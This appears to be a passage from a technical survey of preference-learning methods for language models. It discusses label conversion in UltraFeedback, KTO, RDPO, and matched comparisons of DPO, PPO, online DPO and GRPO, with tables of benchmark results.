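Rajaram and colleagues also propose a method that, like binary labels, ignores which segments people compared. It learns what the preferred segments have in common and rewards similarity to them. Across six tasks and four error rates, it scored higher than Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 cases and averaged 5.5 points higher over all 24. Its scores changed little until 40% of the labels were reversed.

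Random reversals are only a rough model of human error. The original labels already contain mistakes, so "0%" does not mean error-free. If people had mislabelled 20% of the pairs, reversing another 20% at random would bring the total to 32%, since some reversals would correct earlier mistakes. People also make more mistakes on close pairs, where mistakes do less harm, and they may share biases. Measuring the effect of these differences would require people and a simulated labeller to judge the same pairs. Preference Transformer provides both human and computer-generated labels for D4RL tasks, so such a comparison is possible. It would be much more informative on datasets like those of Choi and colleagues, where trivial rewards fail.

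## Language-model datasets converted between preferences and ratings

Most public datasets for training chatbots contain either preferences or ratings, but not both, so researchers often convert the labels to test a method that needs the other format. This keeps the prompts and answers the same, as a fair comparison requires, but one of the methods then trains on labels that no annotator gave. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for HelpSteer2-Preference partly because they consider preferences derived from ratings insufficient.

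### Reducing ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), the best-known converted dataset, started as ratings. For each of about 64,000 prompts, it has four answers from a pool of 17 chatbots. GPT-4 read the four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Separately, it read each answer on its own, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

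DPO needs pairs, so developers usually train on a binarised version, which has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. Here is an invented record before conversion:

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

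Suppose the conversion keeps A as the chosen answer and B as the rejected one. B is a good answer and the most truthful of the four, but the new record marks it only as the loser. Pairing A with D would give a record of the same form. If one rating point equalled one unit of Bradley–Terry reward, people would prefer A to B 56% of the time and A to D 96% of the time. In the converted data, A wins both comparisons every time because the ratings determine the winner, so the gaps can't be estimated from how often the lower-rated answer wins.

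Ties are another problem, because converting ratings to preferences requires dropping them or breaking them arbitrarily. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which form six pairs, for a total of about 384,000 possible pairs. Cui and colleagues list 340,025, and the missing 11% are probably ties.

The conversion also makes the preferences more consistent than people's own, because preferences derived from one score per answer can't be circular. Such a dataset therefore can't show whether one score per answer is adequate, or whether methods designed for circular preferences help. Methods that assume a single hidden reward, including DPO, have an advantage that they might not have with people's direct choices.

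### What audits of UltraFeedback found

Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, noticed that some answers with the highest overall score, 10, had very negative critiques. It traced the problem to about 2,000 records. While working on a fix, it built a new binarised version of the dataset from the average aspect ratings, and the chosen answer changed in about half of the cases. The faulty records make up only about 3% of the prompts, so they can't explain most of the changes. GPT-4 had given the same answers both overall scores and aspect ratings, and the answer with the highest overall score often didn't have the highest average aspect rating.

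This disagreement had only a small effect on training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with DPO separately on 60,908 pairs built from each kind of score. Its average over a range of benchmarks rose from 56.8 to 60.3 with the overall scores and to 61.0 with the aspect ratings. Many of the changed pairs probably contain two answers of similar quality, so it matters little which one is labeled as preferred.

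Cui and colleagues also found a small advantage for the aspect ratings. They trained reward models on a mixture of datasets that included either the aspect ratings or the overall scores, and tested them on human preferences. On WebGPT, a dataset that neither model had trained on, accuracy was 65.2% with aspect ratings and 62.0% with overall scores. On three other datasets, the two were within a percentage point of each other. Cui and colleagues suggest that rating separate aspects is more precise, or that seeing all four answers together helped GPT-4 apply the same standard to each. If the second explanation is right, the aspect ratings are partly comparisons, and an experiment that used them as absolute ratings would understate the difference between ratings and preferences.

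Other audits checked whether the labels pick the better answer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored the pairs in five public datasets with a reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback, the chosen answer scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) reports similar agreement on 500 UltraFeedback pairs, 73.0% for one general reward model and 74.6% for another. Reward models also make mistakes, so some of the disputed labels may be correct, but about a quarter of the labels depend on who or what is judging.

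A third scorer in *Helpful or Safe?*, trained to judge safety, agreed with only 45.2% of the labels, slightly but significantly below chance. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety. That may be true, but Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include safety-related prompts, so many of the pairs may involve no such conflict. When neither answer raises a safety issue, as with two answers about cookery, the safety scorer's ranking means little.

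### Splitting pairs into good and bad examples

The second conversion turns each pair into two examples, one labelled good and the other bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) used it in *KTO* to test Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer. The method is named after two psychologists who studied how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

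Let $r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ measure how much more likely an answer has become since training began. With the default weights, the KTO loss is

$$L = \begin{cases} 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is labelled good,}\\ 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if it is labelled bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference policy. KTO computes one value for each batch by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in that batch. Training pushes good answers above this point and bad answers below it.

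Splitting the pair labels A good and B bad, although B's average rating was 4.5. On another prompt, an answer rated 2.5 may be labeled good because it beat one rated 1.5. The converted data then contain a "bad" answer that is much better than a "good" one. DPO would use only the order within each prompt. The split discards the pairing between the two answers and gives each an absolute label that the comparison doesn't support. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a "naive assumption" and expect a more careful conversion to work better.

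KTO's loss limits the damage from some wrong labels. Each example's gradient is scaled by $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is largest at the reference point. If the policy already strongly favours an answer labelled bad, with $\beta(r - z_0) = 4$, this factor is only 7% of its maximum. KTO therefore gives little weight to labels that contradict what the policy has learned, whether they are mistakes or correct labels on difficult examples. DPO instead gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly. KTO's protection is absent at the start of training, when every answer is at the reference point.

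### KTO's results against DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, using three public preference datasets. GPT-4 judged the trained models' answers against the preferred answers in the datasets. When both methods followed the usual fine-tuning on good answers, they performed about equally well. Without that step, KTO did better on the three Llama models, significantly so on two, and there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. Models trained with DPO alone tended to produce long, rambling answers.

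They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on binarised UltraFeedback and tested it on four benchmarks. The last row shows a KTO run that used only one answer from each pair, which is half the data.

| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
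| KTO, both answers | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

KTO's advantage is large on maths and reasoning and negligible on the other two. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute it partly to noise and circular preferences in the data. The data may be noisy, but preferences derived from GPT-4's scores can't be circular within a prompt.

Two further experiments tested whether KTO needs both answers to a prompt. In the first, the researchers kept only one answer per prompt from OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% on all the answers and 60.0% for DPO. KTO clearly didn't need pairs, but each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so its lead over DPO on the reduced data could be chance. In the second experiment, the researchers discarded up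 to 90% of the good examples and gave the rest more weight to compensate. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters trained this way still did better than one trained with DPO on the full dataset.

These experiments removed the pairing, but the labels still came from comparisons. A "good" answer was one that had been preferred to another, even when the other was no longer in the dataset. The results therefore don't show how KTO would perform on approvals and disapprovals that users gave to single answers.

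Ethayarajh and colleagues used an even simpler conversion. They gave every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1, much like the binary labels in robotics, and trained on these rewards with an offline variant of PPO. This method matched DPO on every model except the largest, but it was sensitive to its settings.

Later evidence doesn't support a general advantage for KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on the same pairs of maths answers and tested them on GSM8K:

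| Parameters | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 34.0% | 33.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 15.3% |
| 7 billion | 83.9% | 80.2% |

The 3-billion-parameter models scored badly because they often failed to give the answer in the required format. KTO was slightly ahead at 1.5 billion parameters and behind at 7 billion. In Li's larger experiment at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs per method, none of the alternatives tested, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO.

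Li's design may have disadvantaged KTO by using the same learning rate for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, although they mostly used DPO's default in their comparisons. Maths answers are also easier to split than chat answers because they are usually right or wrong. The two papers are good evidence that split pairs can train a model about as well as intact ones, but the 13.5-point gain on GSM8K looks specific to its setting.

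### Labels assigned by a reward model

A reward model can convert a preference pair into two ratings by scoring each response. If an annotator preferred A to B but the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 1.6, the converted record contains only the scores and omits the annotator's preference. The audits suggest that a general reward model would reverse about one in four pairs like UltraFeedback's. The scores also add a gap size and a zero point, which comparisons within a prompt do not determine.

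*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) distinguishes two sources of error here. Scoring each answer separately discards information about how answers relate to each other, and a reward model trained on limited data has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Every method trained on a converted dataset inherits both errors. If the reward model is biased towards long answers, for example, the numeric labels will be too.

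The reward model's training data also affects the comparison. If researchers train the model on the same pairs, its scores can average out random mistakes across similar answers, but they contain no new human judgements. If they train it on other data, a method that uses its scores has more information than one that uses only the original labels. Methods that need numerical scores gain most when researchers also use the same reward model to grade the results, as in one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments.

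Ivison and colleagues found another case in which a reward model's benchmark score predicted training results poorly. They trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a larger mixture of datasets. The second scored higher on RewardBench (79.8 against 61.0) and was better at picking the best of 16 answers. But when each model supplied the rewards for PPO, the chatbot trained with the UltraFeedback model averaged slightly higher, at 62.2 against 61.6.

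Researchers can also use reward-model scores to remove pairs with suspicious labels, leaving the other labels unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues combined their five datasets and kept only pairs with a clear prompt, a high-scoring chosen answer and a label that matched the reward model's ranking. A Llama model trained on this mixture averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, barely more than the 54.0 it averaged when trained on the best single dataset, and it became worse at coding and following instructions. Adding about 20,000 pairs to restore the balance of tasks raised the average to 56.0, so the first filter had evidently removed useful examples along with bad ones.

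### Adding rating gaps to preference labels

Viano and colleagues keep preference labels and use numerical rating gaps alongside them. They tested their methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, on binarised UltraFeedback with the rating gaps restored. The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, all already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The baselines included three methods that use only preferences (DPO, IPO and SimPO), one that uses only rating gaps (Distilled DPO), and two that use both (RPO and MAPPO).

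Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Methods that used both kinds of label had the highest win rate in all six combinations of model and benchmark. RDPO came first in three and second or third in the others, ML-RDPO came first in two, and RPO came first in one.

Results depended heavily on how much weight the ratings received. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for Zephyr-7B, which scored 15.1% before training. Smaller values of $\beta_1$ and $V$ give the ratings more weight.

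| RDPO, $\beta_1$ | Win rate | ML-RDPO, $V$ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 1 | 2.4% |
| 1/10 | 23.4% | 1/10 | 17.7% |
| 1/40 | 17.8% | 1/50 | 19.1% |
| 1/100 | 16.0% | 1/100 | 23.5% |
| 1/125 | 15.2% | 1/200 | 19.6% |

(The paper gives the opponent in this table as the starting model, but a model should win about half its comparisons with itself, so the opponent was probably GPT-4.)

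Viano and colleagues chose the best setting for each method from this table and used it for all three models. They did not run a comparable search for DPO. RDPO approaches DPO as $\beta_1$ grows, and at $\beta_1 = 1$ training made the model worse, which suggests that the shared settings may not have suited DPO. The learning rate was twice the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give for DPO at this size. Some of the advantage over DPO could therefore come from tuning.

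At its best setting, $V = 1/100$, ML-RDPO is almost a rating-only method. The preference term in its loss has a gradient of magnitude at most 1 with respect to the policy's implied gap $g$, while the rating term's gradient has magnitude $|\hat g - g|/V$. An error of 0.01 in the gap therefore makes the rating term's gradient as large as the preference term's can ever be. Distilled DPO uses the same rating term alone, but Viano and colleagues trained it at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, so its lower win rates don't isolate the effect of the preference labels.

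In experiments on three much smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, RDPO won more than 90% of comparisons with the starting model. The best $\beta_1$ for the largest of these was 0.005, a twentieth of the value chosen for Zephyr-7B, so a developer can't simply reuse a setting from another model.

### When both labels come from the same rating

The derivation of ML-RDPO assumes that the preference label and the rating gap are independent given the prompt and the pair of answers. This assumption fails in binarised UltraFeedback because the conversion marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The label therefore adds no information beyond the two scores, and a correct likelihood would count GPT-4's judgement only once.

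Suppose GPT-4's ratings put the worse answer first in 25% of pairs. Preferences derived from those ratings would be wrong in the same pairs, so comparing the two labels wouldn't reveal any of the errors. If a separate annotator supplied the preferences with the same error rate but independent errors, both labels would be wrong in about 6% of pairs, and disagreements between them would reveal many of the other mistakes.

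Choosing the winner by rating also distorts the gaps, because the higher rating minus the lower one can't be negative. This violates the method's assumption that rating errors are as likely to shrink a gap as to enlarge it. If two answers are equally good and the noise in their rating difference has a standard deviation of 1 point, the recorded gap averages 0.8 points in favour of the chosen answer.

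The experiments therefore test whether it helps to restore information that binarisation removed. They give some support to the idea that it does, despite the uneven tuning. They can't show how much ratings would add to preferences that people gave separately.

The tests with noisy ratings have a related limitation because they changed only the ratings, while a real mistake by GPT-4 would have changed the preference labels too. Viano and colleagues swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of pairs while training Llama-3.1-8B. RDPO's win rate fell quickly when the ratings had a high weight ($\beta_1 = 1/40$) but hardly changed at the chosen weight of 1/10. Adding random noise to the ratings gave a similar result. In both tests, the unchanged preference labels could compensate for the damaged ratings.

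Another experiment removed the ratings from half the pairs. ML-RDPO still did better than DPO on Mistral-7B, which is useful because ratings may be available for only part of a dataset.

### Checking a conversion

The most direct way to check converted labels is to have annotators label a sample in the target format. For binarised ratings, this means having people compare the two answers directly. With 500 pairs, an agreement rate of 75% between the converted and new labels has a margin of error of about 4 points. This rate is best judged against how often two people agree with each other, since no conversion can be expected to do much better. Breaking agreement down by rating gap also helps, because disagreement is normal when answers are nearly tied but suggests faulty ratings or a different idea of quality when the gap is large.

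Cui and colleagues did a small version of this check. Three students compared 400 pairs, with ties allowed. On average, GPT-4 agreed with a student 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another about 56% of the time. By this measure GPT-4 judged as well as another student, but only 100 of the pairs came from UltraFeedback.

To check split pairs, annotators can judge whether each answer is acceptable on its own. The share of rejected answers they accept shows how often splitting wrongly labeled a rejected answer as bad. UltraFeedback allows an easier first test using its original ratings. Researchers could label every answer above some rating as good, an option that Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest for rated data, and compare KTO trained on those labels with KTO trained on split pairs. Checking scores from a reward model requires native labels that include the strength of each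 preference, because agreement on the order of answers doesn't test the gaps between their scores.

Even when converted labels agree with native ones on a sample, training on them may give different results. If there are enough native labels, researchers can train on both versions. Wang and colleagues did this and found that collected preferences improved a reward model but derived ones did not. If native labels are scarce, researchers can repeat the conversion under another reasonable rule, such as using average aspect ratings instead of overall scores. If changing the rule changes which method does better, the result depends on the conversion as much as on the methods.

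Methods that use rating gaps need a control similar to the trivial rewards in robotics. Shuffling the gap sizes among pairs while keeping each pair's winner would show whether a method benefits from the sizes or only from a different loss. A realistic noise test would add errors to the original ratings, then derive both the winners and the gaps from the noisy ratings.

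## Reward-model training against direct preference training on the same pairs

Two-stage training and DPO both learn from preference pairs, so researchers can compare them without converting any labels. But even when the pairs are identical, two-stage training usually involves generating and scoring new answers, uses more computing power and has more settings to tune. Any of these differences could explain why one method does better.

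### When both routes give the same policy

The derivation of DPO implies that the two routes share an optimum under ideal conditions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves this formally. Every policy implies a score for each answer, $\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. If the reward model can represent exactly the scores that policies can imply, both routes minimise the same Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of scores, and the reward model learns the score that the DPO policy implies. The best policy for that score is the DPO policy, so the reinforcement-learning stage adds nothing. The theorem holds for any number of pairs and any coverage, as long as training finds the exact optimum and the policy network can represent it.

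In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) work out what happens when the reward model can't represent the true reward, the policy network can't represent the best policy, or both. They assume unlimited pairs and perfect optimisation, and measure success by the average true reward minus the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy.

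| Policy network | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can represent the best policy | Can represent the true reward | Both routes reach the best policy |
| Too limited | Can represent the true reward | Two-stage training finds the best policy available; DPO can do worse |
| Can represent the best policy | Too limited | DPO finds the best policy; two-stage training can do worse |
| Too limited | Limited in the same way | Both routes do equally well |
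| Too limited | More or less limited than the policy | Either route can do better |

The result in the second row can occur even though DPO has unlimited pairs, as an example shows. Suppose a prompt has four answers, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 7, 0, 0 and 2, and the reference policy gives each a quarter of the time. The policy network can't distinguish A, B and C, so it can only raise or lower their probabilities together. The group's average reward is 2.33 and D's is 2, so with $\beta = 1$, reinforcement learning on the true rewards multiplies the group's odds by 1.4. DPO's result depends instead on how often the group beats D. A beats D 99.3% of the time, but B and C each do so only 12% of the time. The average is 41%, so DPO multiplies the group's odds by 0.7. The average true reward rises from 2.25 to 2.27 with reinforcement learning and falls to 2.23 with DPO. A's large lead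 over D hardly helps the group under DPO, because A's win rate can't exceed 100%.

Shi and colleagues also give a similar case in which sampling fresh answers does not improve DPO. When both networks have the same limits, DPO with fresh samples can outperform both ordinary methods. But the analysis assumes that this version of DPO has the true preference probabilities for its new answers, so in practice it would need new labels.

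They argue that with language models, the policy is more likely to be the limited network. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, whereas DPO has to learn a value for every token, and the value of an early token depends on all the endings that might follow it. If the reference policy follows a token equally often with endings worth 2 and 0, the token's value at $\beta = 1$ is $\log\frac{e^2+1}{2} = 1.43$. Two-stage training also ends with a policy that has to choose tokens, but only the reward model has to learn from scarce human labels. The policy can then train on as many answers as the developer can generate and score.

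### How many pairs each route needs

An earlier statistical comparison by Nika and colleagues (2024), which Shi and colleagues summarise, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, and leaving out constants, the bounds on the statistical error are

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \;\text{ for two-stage training,}\qquad \frac{d}{\beta n} \;\text{ for DPO.}$$

With 1,000 features and $\beta = 0.1$, the two bounds are equal at 100,000 pairs. Two-stage training has the smaller bound with fewer pairs, and DPO has the smaller bound with more. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that either method does better on a particular problem.

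Shi and colleagues add a lower bound for DPO, using a task in which the policy writes two tokens and only $k$ of the first token's $d$ features affect the reward. This sparsity makes the reward model easier to learn if training includes a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. It doesn't help DPO, because the first token's value also depends on what may follow it, which makes the other features matter too. The reward model's error is at most about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, and DPO's is at least about $d/n$.

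With 2,000 pairs and 1,000 features, five of which matter, these are 0.13 and 0.5. The order reverses above roughly 29,000 pairs, so the result shows an advantage for the reward model only when pairs are scarce. The result also depends on the penalty, which the standard Bradley–Terry loss does not include.

Their experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agree with the theory. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. Reinforcement learning on the true reward did better than DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers. DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. In a separate test on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO, especially with fewer pairs. The models are small and the researchers deliberately imposed the limits on training, so the experiments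 confirm that these cases can occur but don't show which is typical.

### Answers that the pairs leave out

Xu and colleagues also use an example with three answers to show that DPO, unlike two-stage training, can favor an answer that the reference policy never gives. The reference policy gives the first two answers half the time each and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first answer beats the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes it. In two-stage training, the penalty for departing from the reference policy rules out the third answer.

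The example is extreme, because DPO's derivation requires the reference policy to give every answer some probability. But a milder form of the problem can still occur, since the pairs constrain only the answers they contain. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers to each, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23, although that answer did not appear in the pairs. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the pairs, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it applied the penalty to the answers it sampled.

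DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it can fall even when both answers become less likely, as Wills and colleagues point out. The pairs don't determine which other answers gain the lost probability. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the preferred answers in the dataset became less likely as language models were trained. This happened in all their experiments, most clearly in those without fresh samples.

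Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that expresses the problem in terms of coverage. If the dataset contains an answer 1% of the time and a policy gives it 50% of the time, the ratio is 50. Methods such as DPO need such ratios to stay bounded for every policy that training might consider, while online reinforcement learning needs this only for the best policy. They explain that online methods can explore answers missing from the data, but this is only part of an explanation, because a reward model fitted to the same pairs may score those answers wrongly. Sampling these answers does let the developer measure and penalise how far the policy has moved.

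### Xu and colleagues' tuned PPO

In 2024, DPO models topped many academic benchmarks, while companies such as OpenAI used PPO. Xu and colleagues suspected that researchers were using PPO badly, and tested three changes to it, adding them one at a time. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales PPO's estimates of how much better each action was than expected to a consistent average and spread. The second uses larger batches, so each update averages over more answers. The third lets the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy, so the penalty for moving away from the reference doesn't tie the trained policy to its starting point.

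| Training | Dialogue reward | Coding: introductory | Coding: interview | Coding: competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving reference policy | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

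The dialogue column gives the score from a reward model that the team did not use in training. The coding columns give the share of problems in the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of five attempts.

In dialogue, DPO scored 0.611 on the same scale. PPO was therefore already ahead before tuning, and the three changes added only 0.012 to its lead. When GPT-4 compared the answers directly, it preferred tuned PPO in 42% of cases and DPO in 30%, with 28% ties. A version of DPO that repeatedly sampled new answers and labelled them with a reward model scored 0.678, and lost to PPO by 28% to 36%.

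PPO initially made the model worse at coding and improved it only after tuning. But the coding experiments do not compare reward-model training with direct preference training on the same pairs. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise, so it needed no reward model. On the harder CodeContests benchmark, PPO raised the share of solved problems from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and often produced meaningless code. For that benchmark, DPO used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which the model had not written. PPO's advantage also grew with model size, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on APPS after PPO than before it.

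A safety experiment is closer to a matched test. The researchers combined safety and helpfulness labels into one set of pairs, trained Llama 2 7B, and measured helpfulness relative to an existing model.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| + removing pairs of two unsafe answers | 2.46 | 80.8% |
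| + removing pairs of two safe answers | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| PPO | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The main results table uses the DPO version with 95.8% safe answers, which makes DPO look unhelpful. This version was trained without the pairs in which both answers were safe, the only pairs labelled for helpfulness. The DPO version with the highest helpfulness score, 2.46, was more helpful than plain PPO but much less safe. PPO after fine-tuning on safe answers did better on both measures than every DPO version, so its advantage doesn't depend on which version the main results use. But data preparation alone changed DPO's safety rate by 40 percentage points.

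### Ivison and colleagues' five datasets

Ivison and colleagues ran a broader and more closely matched comparison. They started every run from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, and used the same pairs to train either the policy with DPO or a reward model for PPO. The prompts for PPO also came from that dataset. The scores are averages over factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and following instructions.

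| Dataset | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points. The paper gives PPO's largest advantages as 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general performance. On average, PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its average safety advantage of 2.3 points came entirely from Chatbot Arena, where the starting model's safety score of 91.8 fell to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods had similar safety scores.

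The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, even without being shown examples. This may explain part of their advantage on those problems. The choice of dataset had a much larger effect than the choice between PPO and DPO. DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across these five datasets.

The study is good evidence that two-stage training, as developers practised it in 2024, has a small advantage. It doesn't show where the advantage comes from, because PPO uses a different loss from DPO, trains on newly generated answers and has a separate reward model.

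### What fresh answers contribute

Online DPO makes it possible to separate some of these differences. The policy writes new answers during training, a reward model or another judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy then trains on the pair with the usual DPO loss. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey, places such methods between offline preference training and full reinforcement learning. (The survey notes that they remain limited by what the policy actually writes.)

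Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training using the same loss, IPO, a squared-error relative of DPO's. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the preference labels in place of a human. They used these labels either to train a policy directly (offline) or to train a separate preference model, which then labelled new answers from the policy (online). Online training reached higher peak performance on all four datasets, and generally did better at the same distance from the starting policy.

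They then tried to give offline training the same benefits:

- They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained on them in random order. This brought little improvement on three of the datasets, though it nearly closed the gap on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did.
- They built a dataset from the answers of the best online policies, to test whether offline training only needed better answers. The resulting policy was barely better than the starting model.
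- They generated pairs with a policy close to the starting model, which did help offline training.

Variety and quality alone are therefore not enough. The answers need to resemble those that the policy currently writes.

Swamy and colleagues trained a policy with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, and trained a reward model on the same pairs from the same starting model. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post in the dataset, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair. Both versions of DPO used the same loss, settings and number of updates. GPT-4o preferred the online policy's summaries more often, and the difference in win rate stayed at about 10–12 points when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the human labels.

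The policy generated all the new summaries for a round before that round of training began, so this result doesn't require constant sampling. However, when the original pairs already came from the starting model, online DPO from that model did only about as well as offline DPO. A large part of the first gain may therefore come from replacing other models' answers with the policy's own. In the same experiment, though, a round of online DPO after offline DPO still improved the policy.

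The benefit of repeated sampling is clearer in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025). They compared several versions of DPO with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a newer reinforcement-learning method. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, so answers above the average become more likely. All the DPO versions started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained on the model's own answers. The offline baseline kept using the starting model's answers throughout, while the others sampled new ones at different intervals.

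| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, policy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

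The maths and chat results come from separate training runs. In maths, refreshing the answer-writing policy every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing it at every step (58.9), but in chat the 100-step interval made training too unstable.

Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well in these chat experiments. Online DPO uses the reward only to identify the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, while GRPO also uses the sizes of the score differences, which gave it no clear advantage here. The reward model came from another project and was not trained on a matched set of human preference pairs, so the comparison provides better evidence about training on newly generated answers than about how best to use a fixed preference dataset.

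Li's maths experiments, whose pairs came from the models' own attempts, also included a version of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, it solved 58.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 54.4% for fine-tuning on correct solutions without preferences. On MATH, a harder benchmark, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other, and the GRPO version fell from first to fourth. Li had no GRPO results for larger models. SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and adjusts for length, was the worst of the main preference methods at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and the best at 7 billion (85.8%). A ranking from one model size and one task is therefore poor evidence of how the methods would rank at other sizes or on other tasks.

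For now, a developer with a fixed set of pairs should usually expect better results from fitting a reward model and sampling new answers than from training once on the pairs with DPO. Whether the policy then trains with DPO's loss or by reinforcement learning seems to matter less. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that better offline losses might still close the gap in some settings. That remains possible, but Li tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss and found no significant improvement.

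### Why a reward model can help without new labels

Training on fresh answers helps even when the reward model has learned from the same pairs. This is surprising because scoring new answers adds no human judgements, and fitting a reward model can only lose information from the pairs. Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so the reward model can learn to judge from limited data. Training the policy on the reward model's scores then restricts the search to policies that are best for some simple reward.

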